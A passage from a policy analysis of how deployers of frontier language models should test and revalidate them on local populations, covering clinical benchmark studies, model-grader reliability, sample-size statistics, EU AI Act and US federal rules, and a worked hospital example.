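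Experts graded answers to 506 of the questions, 105 of them in Kinyarwanda. Meditron-70B, a medical model, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English on a five-point scale, but still higher than local doctors and nurses. The questions in the two languages were different, so some of the drop may be due to differences in difficulty.

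Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. They chose up to 46 from each of 12 areas of care so that rare but serious areas, such as critical care, had enough cases. A deployer that samples this way should weight each area by its share of real requests before reporting an overall error rate. All five models outscored Kenyan doctors on accuracy and safety, though more than half of the doctors had less than a year of experience. Including human answers helps a deployer decide whether the model's error rate is acceptable, because people working without the model also make mistakes.

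As with risk models, a silent run on live data should follow. This works well for a tool like AI Consult that comments on completed notes, but less well for a chatbot, because a user's second message depends on the first reply. A model that can send emails or change records needs a copy of those systems for the silent run, so that its actions have no real effects.

### Checking model graders against experts

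Experts should grade answers against written examples of minor and serious errors, without knowing which model or person wrote each answer. In Mwaniki and colleagues' study, two physicians graded each answer and discussed any difference of more than one point. If they still disagreed, a third physician decided.

Human grading is expensive. Grading 300 answers twice each would cost about $5,500 at the $9.17 per assessment that Rutunda and colleagues paid. Another model can grade an answer for a few cents, but its accuracy varies by language and subject.

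In Kenya, GPT-4.1's ratings agreed with physicians' ratings more often than two physicians agreed with each other. But it estimated that AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 22%, while the physicians estimated 13%. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of five model graders matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria for answers to Rwandan questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh, and most of the graders did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. In the government institutes' exercise, the model grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

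A weak grader can report a gap between languages that doesn't exist. Suppose a model makes serious errors in 3% of its answers in both English and Kinyarwanda, and the grader catches 80% of them. If the grader also wrongly flags 3% of good English answers and 10% of good Kinyarwanda answers, it will report error rates of about 5% and 12%. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured refusals in ten African languages and found a related problem. Its own grader found more refusals than a standard one did, possibly because its own could read longer texts without cutting them off.

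The deployer should therefore have experts grade a random sample of answers in each language and compare their grades with the model's. Then experts can read every answer the model flags plus a random sample of the rest, because the flagged answers alone would not show what the model misses.

### How many cases to test

Suppose 300 random cases contain no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% for *p*. When no serious errors are found, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

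| Cases with no serious errors | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding no serious errors in 300 cases is useful, but the true error rate could still be 1%. At Penda, which has about 400,000 visits a year, that would mean about 4,000 visits with a serious error. If 30 of the 300 cases were in Yoruba, the error rate in Yoruba could still be 9.5%. Running those 30 cases ten times each would show how much the answers vary, but it would not replace testing 270 new Yoruba cases.

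Comparing two error rates takes more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases per group is:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 cases per group. At the Rwandan rate, two expert grades for each of the 2,280 answers across both groups would cost about $42,000. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 cases per group. These sample sizes are enough only if the cases are independent, so a deployer that takes many cases from the same few users needs more cases.

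### When the developer changes the model

A deployer may have to repeat the comparison often because models are replaced quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page listed models from the Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 families and marked one model as deprecated. By November 2026, none of those models remained on the page. Research on outcomes takes longer. The Kenyan trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results came out in 2026, when newer models had overtaken GPT-4o.

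Even the version used in a study can be hard to determine. Agweyu and colleagues say that the tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April. Either the model changed during the trial or the description is imprecise. A deployer should record the exact version behind every answer and use a fixed version if the developer offers one.

Before switching versions, the deployer can do a *regression test*, which runs the same local cases through the old and new versions. This needs fewer cases than two separate samples, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If the old version fails on 2% of cases, the new one fails on 4%, and half of the old version's failures recur, about 780 cases are enough instead of 2,280. The same grader should assess both sets of answers, since a change of grader could make an unchanged model look better or worse.

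The deployer should hide some test cases from the people who write the model's instructions. Otherwise they may adjust the instructions until the model passes the cases they know, without improving its answers to new ones. The deployer should also add recent cases, because users' requests change.

A new version can be more accurate and still work badly on site. Penda designed AI Consult to make swapping models easy, but tuned its red and yellow warnings with examples written for GPT-4o. Another model might respond to those examples differently and bring back the excess warnings. Penda also found that a quick answer mattered more than the better reasoning of slower models. A regression test should therefore measure speed and the number of warnings as well as errors. Changes to the instructions, documents or connected tools call for the same test, even if the model does not change.

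If the new version fails the local test, the deployer can keep using the old one only until the developer withdraws it. Before then, the deployer has to rewrite its instructions to the model, find another supplier or stop using the model for the languages and tasks it failed on. Unlike a county with a faulty pretrial tool, the deployer can often fix the problem itself by rewriting the instructions.

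## Duties that deployers of frontier models already have

No general law in the European Union or the United States requires an organisation to test a frontier model on its own users before relying on it, but two rules come close. A White House memorandum directs US federal agencies to test AI before it becomes a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. The EU's AI Act will treat some deployers as developers, which brings testing duties, but not before December 2027.

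### What the EU AI Act asks of developers

The Act's strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are part of regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

Under the Act, a system's *provider* is the organisation that puts it on the market. A frontier model often reaches people through three organisations. OpenAI might build the model, a software company might turn it into a recruitment tool, and an employer might use the tool to screen applicants. The software company is then the provider of the high-risk system, and the employer is the deployer.

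The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. The European Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still in draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

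The provider's duty on data is the closest the Act comes to requiring evidence from the target population. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, with statistical properties suited to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires. A recruitment tool sold for use in Portugal would need test data that suit Portuguese applicants.

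However, the provider writes the intended purpose and can write it broadly. A tool for "employers in the EU" could meet the standard with data pooled from several countries, because the Act allows providers to meet it with a combination of data sets. Article 10 does not require separate results for each country or employer, so poor performance in Portugal could go unnoticed if the average is good.

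It is also unclear how a software company can vouch for the training data of a frontier model it did not build. The company does control its own test cases, so Article 10 will probably affect those most.

### What the Act asks of deployers

The deployer's own duties are lighter. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the text enacted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Two further duties concern local performance.

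The first duty is that a deployer who controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A clinic could breach this duty by asking patients their weight when the system expects a measured one. However, the system can still produce poor outputs from data that meet this standard.

The second duty is to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions require an employer to have experts re-grade 300 random applications every quarter, the employer must do so. The provider can therefore create a duty of local validation by writing one into its instructions. It has a commercial reason not to, since customers may prefer a product that requires less work. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

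A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. But this duty depends on the deployer noticing a problem, and one that never measures errors has less reason to suspect any.

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain users of credit and insurance systems. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things the assessment must contain:

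- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

None of the six measures how the system performs on local people. The deployer must take the provider's information into account when describing the risks, so the only error rates in the document may come from elsewhere. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, in "similar cases", but neither the Article nor California's SB 36 defines "similar". The deployer must send the results to the authorities, and must update the assessment if it thinks something has changed.

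An ordinary private employer does not have to do this assessment, even though hiring is one of the high-risk purposes. The European Commission's *Recital 96* links private organisations' duty to tasks in the public interest, such as education, healthcare and housing.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties, including those on data, in three situations set out in the European Commission's *Article 25*:

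- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A deployer of a frontier model is most likely to become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the model's purpose. An employer that instructs a general assistant to rank job applicants probably becomes a provider in this way, whereas one that buys a finished recruitment tool remains a deployer. As a provider, the employer has to test the system with data suited to the applicants and setting it has in mind. Because the employer is the only user, this testing comes close to local validation.

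The two employers may use the same underlying model and make the same mistakes, but only the second, which built its own tool, has to test. This has some logic, because a software company has already tested the first employer's tool and nobody has tested the second's. But the software company's test may not have included applicants like the first employer's.

The amended Article requires the original provider to help the new one by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a term would have all the duties of a provider without the right to this help.

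The exception does not apply to a separate paragraph on suppliers, which requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source suppliers are generally exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. The Article does not cover cases where a model developer with thousands of customers refuses to negotiate. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on these shared responsibilities and on what counts as a substantial modification, according to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

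Other rules apply to organisations that alter a general-purpose model itself. A modified model counts as new if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick. The modifier's duties then cover only its own changes, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. Few deployers will come near that threshold, since written instructions like Penda Health's use no training compute.

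### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that 15 categories of use qualify, including diagnosing patients, pretrial release, federal hiring and access to benefits. The list also includes translation when the translated response is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision.

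Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the agency must still test it by another method, such as sending the service questions and examining the answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in Bridges.

The agency must also write an impact assessment, have somebody outside the development team review it, and keep monitoring the AI for changes in the system or its context. The assessment must include a reassessment schedule and a procedure for reassessing after significant modifications. OMB counts a significant change in context or purpose as a modification, so moving a tool to a different population could trigger a new assessment even if the software stays the same. This comes closer to a general revalidation duty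 than anything else in EU or US AI rules.

The duty to test is still vague. An English benchmark could hardly predict real outcomes for Yoruba speakers, but the memorandum does not specify whose data the test must use, how many cases it needs or what result is good enough. An agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply with the required practices, but a bad test result is not in itself non-compliance, because the agency has done the test and an official can sign to accept the risk.

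There are also several ways out:

- Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out where possible.
- The same officer can waive a requirement in writing, if meeting it would increase risk overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary where the law allows.
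- An agency can decide that a use on the presumed list is not really high-impact, as long as it documents why.
- The intelligence agencies do not have to follow the required practices.

### What agencies report

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 that agencies reported for 2025. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on risk.

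According to a tally of OMB's data in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies reported finished pre-deployment tests for 45 of the 445 uses and tests in progress for 82. They left the answer blank for the other 318. These blanks overstate the lack of testing, because agencies have to answer only for fully deployed uses. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 uses but had only 90 in full operation in April. Of the 127 uses with an answer, about a third had a finished test.

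The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a multiple-choice question on whether the agency has done pre-deployment testing, but no field for the result or the number of cases. Even complete answers would therefore not show whether the AI works.

The deadline had some effect. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Labor reported that it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the risk fields for its 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others from full operation. But five departments had not posted updates, including Justice and Homeland Security, which together account for 38% of the high-impact uses.

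Waivers were rare, perhaps because reclassifying a use is easier. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot assistants at one laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of the downgrades may be right, since a tool that searches documents need not affect anybody's rights, but outsiders have little information with which to judge them.

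The same phrase now removes most AI in federal hiring from the testing duty. In August 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the evidence and the AI's logic supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that the AI's summaries and recommendations can still strongly affect who gets the job.

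OPM's argument works for an applicant whose file the official reads in full, but it is weaker for everyone else. If a model ranks 500 applicants and the official reads the top 20, nobody has independently reviewed the other 480, and the model is the main reason they were rejected.

Better contracts could make testing easier, but agencies are slow to learn from one another. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that four agencies did not require staff to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing were useful. The four included the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which runs the website meant for sharing those lessons.

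### Colorado repeals its duties, and California makes testing useful

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than any other US state law. It required deployers of high-risk AI to assess its impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The assessment had to list the metrics used to evaluate the system, but deployers did not have to measure these on their own customers.

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). When automated tools materially influence important decisions about consumers, deployers will instead have transparency and documentation duties, and consumers will have certain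 rights.

Developers will also have to tell deployers less under Colorado's new law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that the old law required summaries of training data and known discrimination risks, which would have helped a deployer judge how much its customers differed from the people in the developer's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The attorney general must write disclosure rules by the same date.

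California's Civil Rights Council adopted employment rules, in effect since October 2025, that give deployers reasons to test for bias but do not require it. In a discrimination case, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to the claim and to the employer's defence. So are the quality, scope and date of the tests, their results, and how the employer responded. An employer that relied on a vendor's old study of a different population would presumably have a weaker defence than one with a recent test on its own applicants.

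The state's privacy regulator has separate rules for businesses that let automated technology replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must generally let people opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out from some hiring tools if the tool works for the employer's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would need some evidence of both, and a local test is the obvious source. But a tool that only advises a human decision-maker may fall outside these rules, much as it may fall outside M-25-21.

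### Most new policy is aimed at developers

American policymakers focus far more on the companies that build frontier models than on the organisations that use them. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework to vet advanced models for national security risks in the 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, which the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, criticises. The September 2026 accord between AI companies and the White House is also aimed mostly at developers, as are the main frontier AI bills in Congress.

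That focus makes sense for dangers that are the same everywhere. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, one good test before release protects every country, and it would be wasteful for each customer to repeat it. But a developer cannot test in the same way for a clinic's outdated medicine list or the wording of a benefits office's letters.

### What developers ask of their customers

Developers could fill part of this gap through their terms of use, but those terms mostly require human review. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to check consumer-facing advice or decisions in areas such as law, healthcare and insurance. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Neither policy requires customers to measure an error rate on their own cases.

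Human review is a poor replacement for that measurement. In Nairobi, more than half of the harmful recommendations that the physician panel identified ended up in clinicians' final notes. A deployer can't know how many harmful recommendations its own reviewers let through without measuring.

OpenAI's condition may also leave European customers unsure of their rights. Under the Act, a provider must help a customer unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A policy that allows such use under human review does not obviously do that.

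Model documentation is sometimes more demanding than the terms of use. In its 2024 model card for Llama 3.1, Meta tells developers to run safety tests tailored to their own application before deploying it. Meta lists eight supported languages and strongly discourages using the model to converse in others without further training and controls. Tagalog, one of the languages in the small safety test described earlier, is not among the eight. Anthropic's advice on testing languages is equally sensible, but it is only advice on a web page, and the scores beside it do not cover any particular job or setting.

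### Uses that fall through

The table lists five plausible uses of a frontier model. The two European examples assume that the high-risk duties have started.

| Use | Closest rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A US shop's chatbot answers customers in Vietnamese | General consumer law | Any test of the Vietnamese answers |
| A US bank screens loan applications with a language model | Lending discrimination law | The model validation that bank supervisors recommend, because their 2026 guidance excludes generative AI |
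| A US federal agency summarises and ranks job applicants | M-25-21 | All required testing, if the agency follows OPM's advice |
| A private employer in the EU uses a recruitment tool it bought | Article 26 of the AI Act | A rights assessment, and any measurement of errors among its own applicants |
| A city in the EU uses a system it bought to decide on benefits | Articles 26 and 27 of the AI Act | Local performance data in the rights assessment |

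The hospital rules described earlier leave a similar gap.

Shop chatbots are the most common use and usually the least dangerous, so requiring a validation study for every refund query would be excessive. But a general-purpose model answers whatever customers ask, and a pharmacy's chatbot will eventually be asked about doses. Rules based on the deployer's stated purpose are poorly suited to such questions.

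The city, by contrast, has plenty of paperwork to complete, but completing it may not reveal how often the system fails there. Suppose the provider tested its benefits system in another country and found that it wrongly rejected 4% of eligible people. In this city, where applicants more often have irregular work and incomplete records, the true figure is 12%. Among 5,000 eligible applicants, the system would wrongly reject 600 people rather than 200. The city could still send the authorities a complete assessment that describes the affected groups, risks, oversight and complaints process but relies on the provider's 4%. Unless the provider's instructions call for it, Articles 26 and 27 do not specifically require the city to re-check a sample of its own rejections, which is how it would discover the higher error rate.

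## Possible revalidation duties for deployers of frontier models

A law requiring the city to re-check a sample of its own rejections would have to specify who must test, when, on what and against which criterion. It would also have to specify how much evidence can come from elsewhere, who supplies access, what the city publishes and what happens if the system fails. No published proposal seems to answer all of these questions. The options below are inferences from the older regimes unless attributed to a named author, and the judgements about which would work best are also inferences.

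### Who has to test

A general law could apply the "principal basis" condition in the US memorandum M-25-21 to companies as well. But agencies have avoided that condition by saying that an official makes the real decision. A size threshold, like the $30 billion in assets in the US bank guidance, is harder to dispute but leaves out the small organisations that depend most on vendors. The FDA puts most duties on the company that sells the product. This approach covers many users by regulating a few firms, but then nobody has to look for faults that arise on site.

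*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares similar choices for firms that modify somebody else's model. It recommends voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers, with direct duties for downstream firms only where they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. It leaves aside organisations that use a model unmodified, although a clinic or employer can cause local harm that way.

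A duty based on consequences would suit local testing better. It would apply wherever a wrong answer could deprive somebody of treatment, income, housing or liberty, whether or not a person signs off on the output. It would cover a pharmacy's chatbot but not one that handles a shop's refunds.

### What triggers a test

California's three-year cycle for pretrial tools is too slow for frontier models, since Anthropic's language page listed a completely new set of models after 13 months. Forensic laboratories also test after particular events, such as a move to a new building or a change in the software's algorithm. For frontier models, the events that trigger a re-test could include a new language, user group, task or model version, and changes to the model's instructions or to the documents or tools connected to it.

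New model versions should be re-tested even if they are better on average. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models judge how relevant a passage is to a search query. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human judges fell from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions and rose from 39% to 45% under another. One new version of Gemini Flash Lite improved overall but misjudged 5.7% of the cases its predecessor had got right.

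Deployers do not always know when something has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites routing errors at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with no change visible to customers. In the paper's own trial, a database function from the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next, although chance could explain a single case. A list of events that trigger re-testing therefore needs to be supplemented by regular checks, such as a short fixed test every week. Clinical laboratories already run similar checks with daily control samples.

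### What to test

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls for tests of complete interactions in the intended population and setting. It describes a study in which models that performed well alone did not do as well with real users, who left out information and did not always follow good recommendations. This finding is a reason against a rule that would accept the developer's tests of the bare model the way the hiring guidelines accept a test publisher's study.

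The closest existing precedent is the internal validation that each forensic laboratory does with its own instruments and staff. A pilot in Singapore applied a similar idea to generative AI in 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. This shows that such testing is feasible for deployers who volunteer, but it doesn't show how much it would cost other deployers.

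Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, object that monitoring every task separately is impractical and can miss faults shared across tasks. They also question the usual reason for retesting, that patients drift away from the training data, because language models were never trained for one hospital's patients. They still expect a model to behave differently between populations in ways that are hard to predict, so its behavior still needs to be measured.

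Kellogg and colleagues instead propose monitoring abilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that use them. Suppose a fault affects 1% of summaries. A test of 100 discharge summaries would miss it 37% of the time, but a test of 300 summaries from three tasks would miss it only 5% of the time. They accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. A revalidation duty could likewise require one test for each shared ability and a separate test for each task where an error could do serious harm.

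### Who sets the criterion

US forensic laboratories set their own limits, so those in Las Vegas and Sacramento treat the same likelihood ratio differently. Idaho's legislature tried to write a criterion into law, then dropped it. Clinical laboratories take their criterion from a professional body. Their 20-person check passes too many unsuitable reference ranges, but a laboratory cannot set the pass mark after seeing the results.

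Chishti and colleagues want each deployer to write measurable limits into a "production contract" and to block any model update that breaks them. Their example for a coding assistant requires more than 95% of database code to pass its tests and allows no security violations. They admit they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition.

A limit of zero also gives deployers a reason to run small tests. A model that breaks a rule once in 1,000 answers has a 98% chance of passing a test of 25 cases, but only a 37% chance of passing one of 1,000. A regulator or professional body should therefore define a serious error and set the minimum number of cases. The deployer could then choose its own limit, as long as it publishes the limit before testing.

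### When outside evidence is enough

Under the hiring guidelines, an employer can rely on an outside study if the jobs are substantially the same. Regulation B lets a lender rely on outside evidence until it has enough loans of its own, but sets no deadline, so a deployer under a similar rule could put off its own test indefinitely. Clinical laboratories combine the manufacturer's figures with a small local check. This approach seems to fit frontier models best, because the developer can run far more tests than any customer but cannot see the customer's documents, staff or patients.

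*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) reports a test of six models on clinical questions in English and Hausa, a West African language. All six answered competently in English, and a frontier model also did well in Hausa, but the smaller models' competence did not carry over. The paper advises against relying on models below the frontier for clinical guidance in a language in which nobody has evaluated them. The test covered only 128 responses, and initial agreement about which were harmful was poor. The evidence for testing the smaller models is stronger than the evidence for exempting the largest.

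Small deployers would also need somewhere to get outside evidence. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) proposed shared testing services for US healthcare, and the Coalition for Health AI planned about 30 of them. The coalition abandoned the plan in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said that hospitals cared more about monitoring the tools they already had. One large, well-funded health system was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Federal officials later refused to use taxpayers' money to fund such laboratories.

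Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the first service to open tested models on nationally representative data but could not do local validation for health systems.

Regional test sets would let deployers share test cases in local languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) recommends that research institutions build such sets for African languages. But a region also needs the means to use them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and the joint tests by government institutes. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated data for one joint test, but there is no record of it running the models. Teams that designed tests without controlling the computing, funding or model access were at most partly independent. A region in that position may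 be unable to repeat its test when a new version of the model comes out.

### Who supplies access, and what becomes public

After Bridges, a British police force cannot cite the vendor's secrecy as an excuse for a missing test. M-25-21 directs agencies to test a model through its outputs when its workings are secret. Both leave the testing to the deployer, while the EU's AI Act will require some suppliers to agree in writing to provide information and access. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests dividing the work so that each organisation handles the risks for which it has the information or ability to act, and developers pass on what their customers need.

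To retest a frontier model, the deployer needs notice of a new version and a period when both the old and new versions are available. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) says that hospitals should require vendors to highlight version changes that may affect patient safety. A large hospital system might get this into a contract. A small clinic has little bargaining power and would probably need a law that requires it.

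Existing rules differ in how much must be published. SB 36 requires California agencies to publish the whole study, while the federal AI inventory records that a test took place but not its result. Forensic laboratories often publish summaries without the number of samples. For frontier models, *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a public repository for test results, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a way to display and compare them, but neither obliges anyone to contribute.

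A compulsory register could record the model version, language, task, number of cases, number of serious errors and the limit set for them in advance. The cases should stay private, because they may contain patients' details and developers could train later models on them. A certificate for the whole organisation would be less useful. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary one in 2026, but it does not validate individual AI tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

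### What happens after a failure

SB 36 sets no consequence for a bad result, and there is no documented case of a county dropping its tool because of one. M-25-21 lets an official accept the risk in writing. A US clinical laboratory, however, cannot report patients' results until its checks succeed. Deployers of frontier models should follow the laboratory rule by default where people can do the work without the model.

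Switching off a failing model depends on people still being available to do the work. Joyce and colleagues recommend planning a substitute workflow before launch. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff may lose skills they no longer practise, which would make a failing model hard to switch off. They suggest requiring professionals to regularly do important tasks without AI.

Banning a model can do more harm than using it when there is no good substitute. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Clinicians who do attempt a translation often use tools such as Google Translate, generally without their institution's approval, according to *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department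 Discharge Instructions*. Here, a limited launch with a bilingual reader would be safer than either a full launch or a ban. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes this kind of staged deployment, which starts with tests of the base model, then of the product, and often ends with silent trials, pilots or gradual rollouts.

### A hospital group adds Spanish

Suppose a hospital group uses a frontier model to draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians read each English draft before sending it. The group now wants drafts for the 12,000 messages it receives in Spanish each year. This design is an illustration, not a published protocol, and its figures are assumptions unless a source is cited.

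The new language triggers a test even though the model has not changed. It also weakens clinician review as a safeguard, because many clinicians who can correct an English draft cannot read a Spanish one.

The group draws 400 past Spanish messages at random and runs them through the complete system. Two bilingual clinicians independently grade each reply. A serious error is one that could injure a patient or delay urgent care. The model passes if it makes no more than three such errors, which puts the upper 95% bound on its serious error rate just below 2%.

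| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 86% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 4% |
| 4% | Under 0.1% |

A 2% error rate would mean 240 serious errors a year, so the group might want a stricter limit. Allowing three errors but keeping the upper bound on the error rate below 1% would take about 775 messages, nearly twice the work. The group could also grade replies from its current bilingual staff for comparison.

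Reviewers stop at the fourth serious error, because the model has then failed. If 4% of replies contain one, they will stop after about 100 replies on average, so rejecting a bad model takes little work.

Random messages include few emergencies, so the group adds 60 emergency messages about problems such as chest pain and overdoses. The model fails if it misses any of them. A model that misses 5% of emergencies would pass this part about 5% of the time, and one that misses 1% would pass 55% of the time, so many fairly good models will fail at first. The group can correct the instructions and try once more with new messages, but with unlimited attempts a bad model would eventually pass.

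*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that each day clinicians handle up to 20 messages and spend 50 minutes in their inbox, which is at least two and a half minutes per message. The estimate below allows five minutes for each grading.

| Task | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|
| Grading 400 ordinary replies twice | 67 |
| Grading 60 emergency replies twice | 10 |
| A third grading where reviewers disagree (15% of replies) | 6 |
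| Training three reviewers for four hours each | 12 |
| Total | 95 |

If the model passes, two clinics use it for a month while bilingual staff read every reply before it goes out. The group then extends it to the other clinics, and a reviewer grades 50 random replies a month, which takes about four hours.

The fallback is the bilingual staff who answer Spanish messages now. They spend about ten hours a week on these messages, at two and a half minutes each, and the group has to keep those hours available. If testing takes three weeks, staff answer about 700 messages as usual, so the delay does little harm. It would do more harm at a hospital that currently replies to Spanish messages in English.

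When the developer announces a new version, the group runs the same 460 messages through it before switching. Reviewers grade all 60 emergency replies, every ordinary reply that a model grader flags, and 100 of the unflagged ones. If the grader flags 40 replies, this takes 33 hours. The new version must meet the original limits. If any of the 100 unflagged replies contains a serious error, reviewers also grade the remaining 260, which takes another 43 hours.

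This retest is weaker than the first test. If the 100 unflagged replies contain no serious errors, the rate among all unflagged replies could still be 3%. The model grader also has to stay on a fixed version, since Yu and colleagues found that updates change such graders too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends revalidating them periodically. If the developer withdraws the old version before the new one passes the retest, Spanish messages go back to the bilingual staff.

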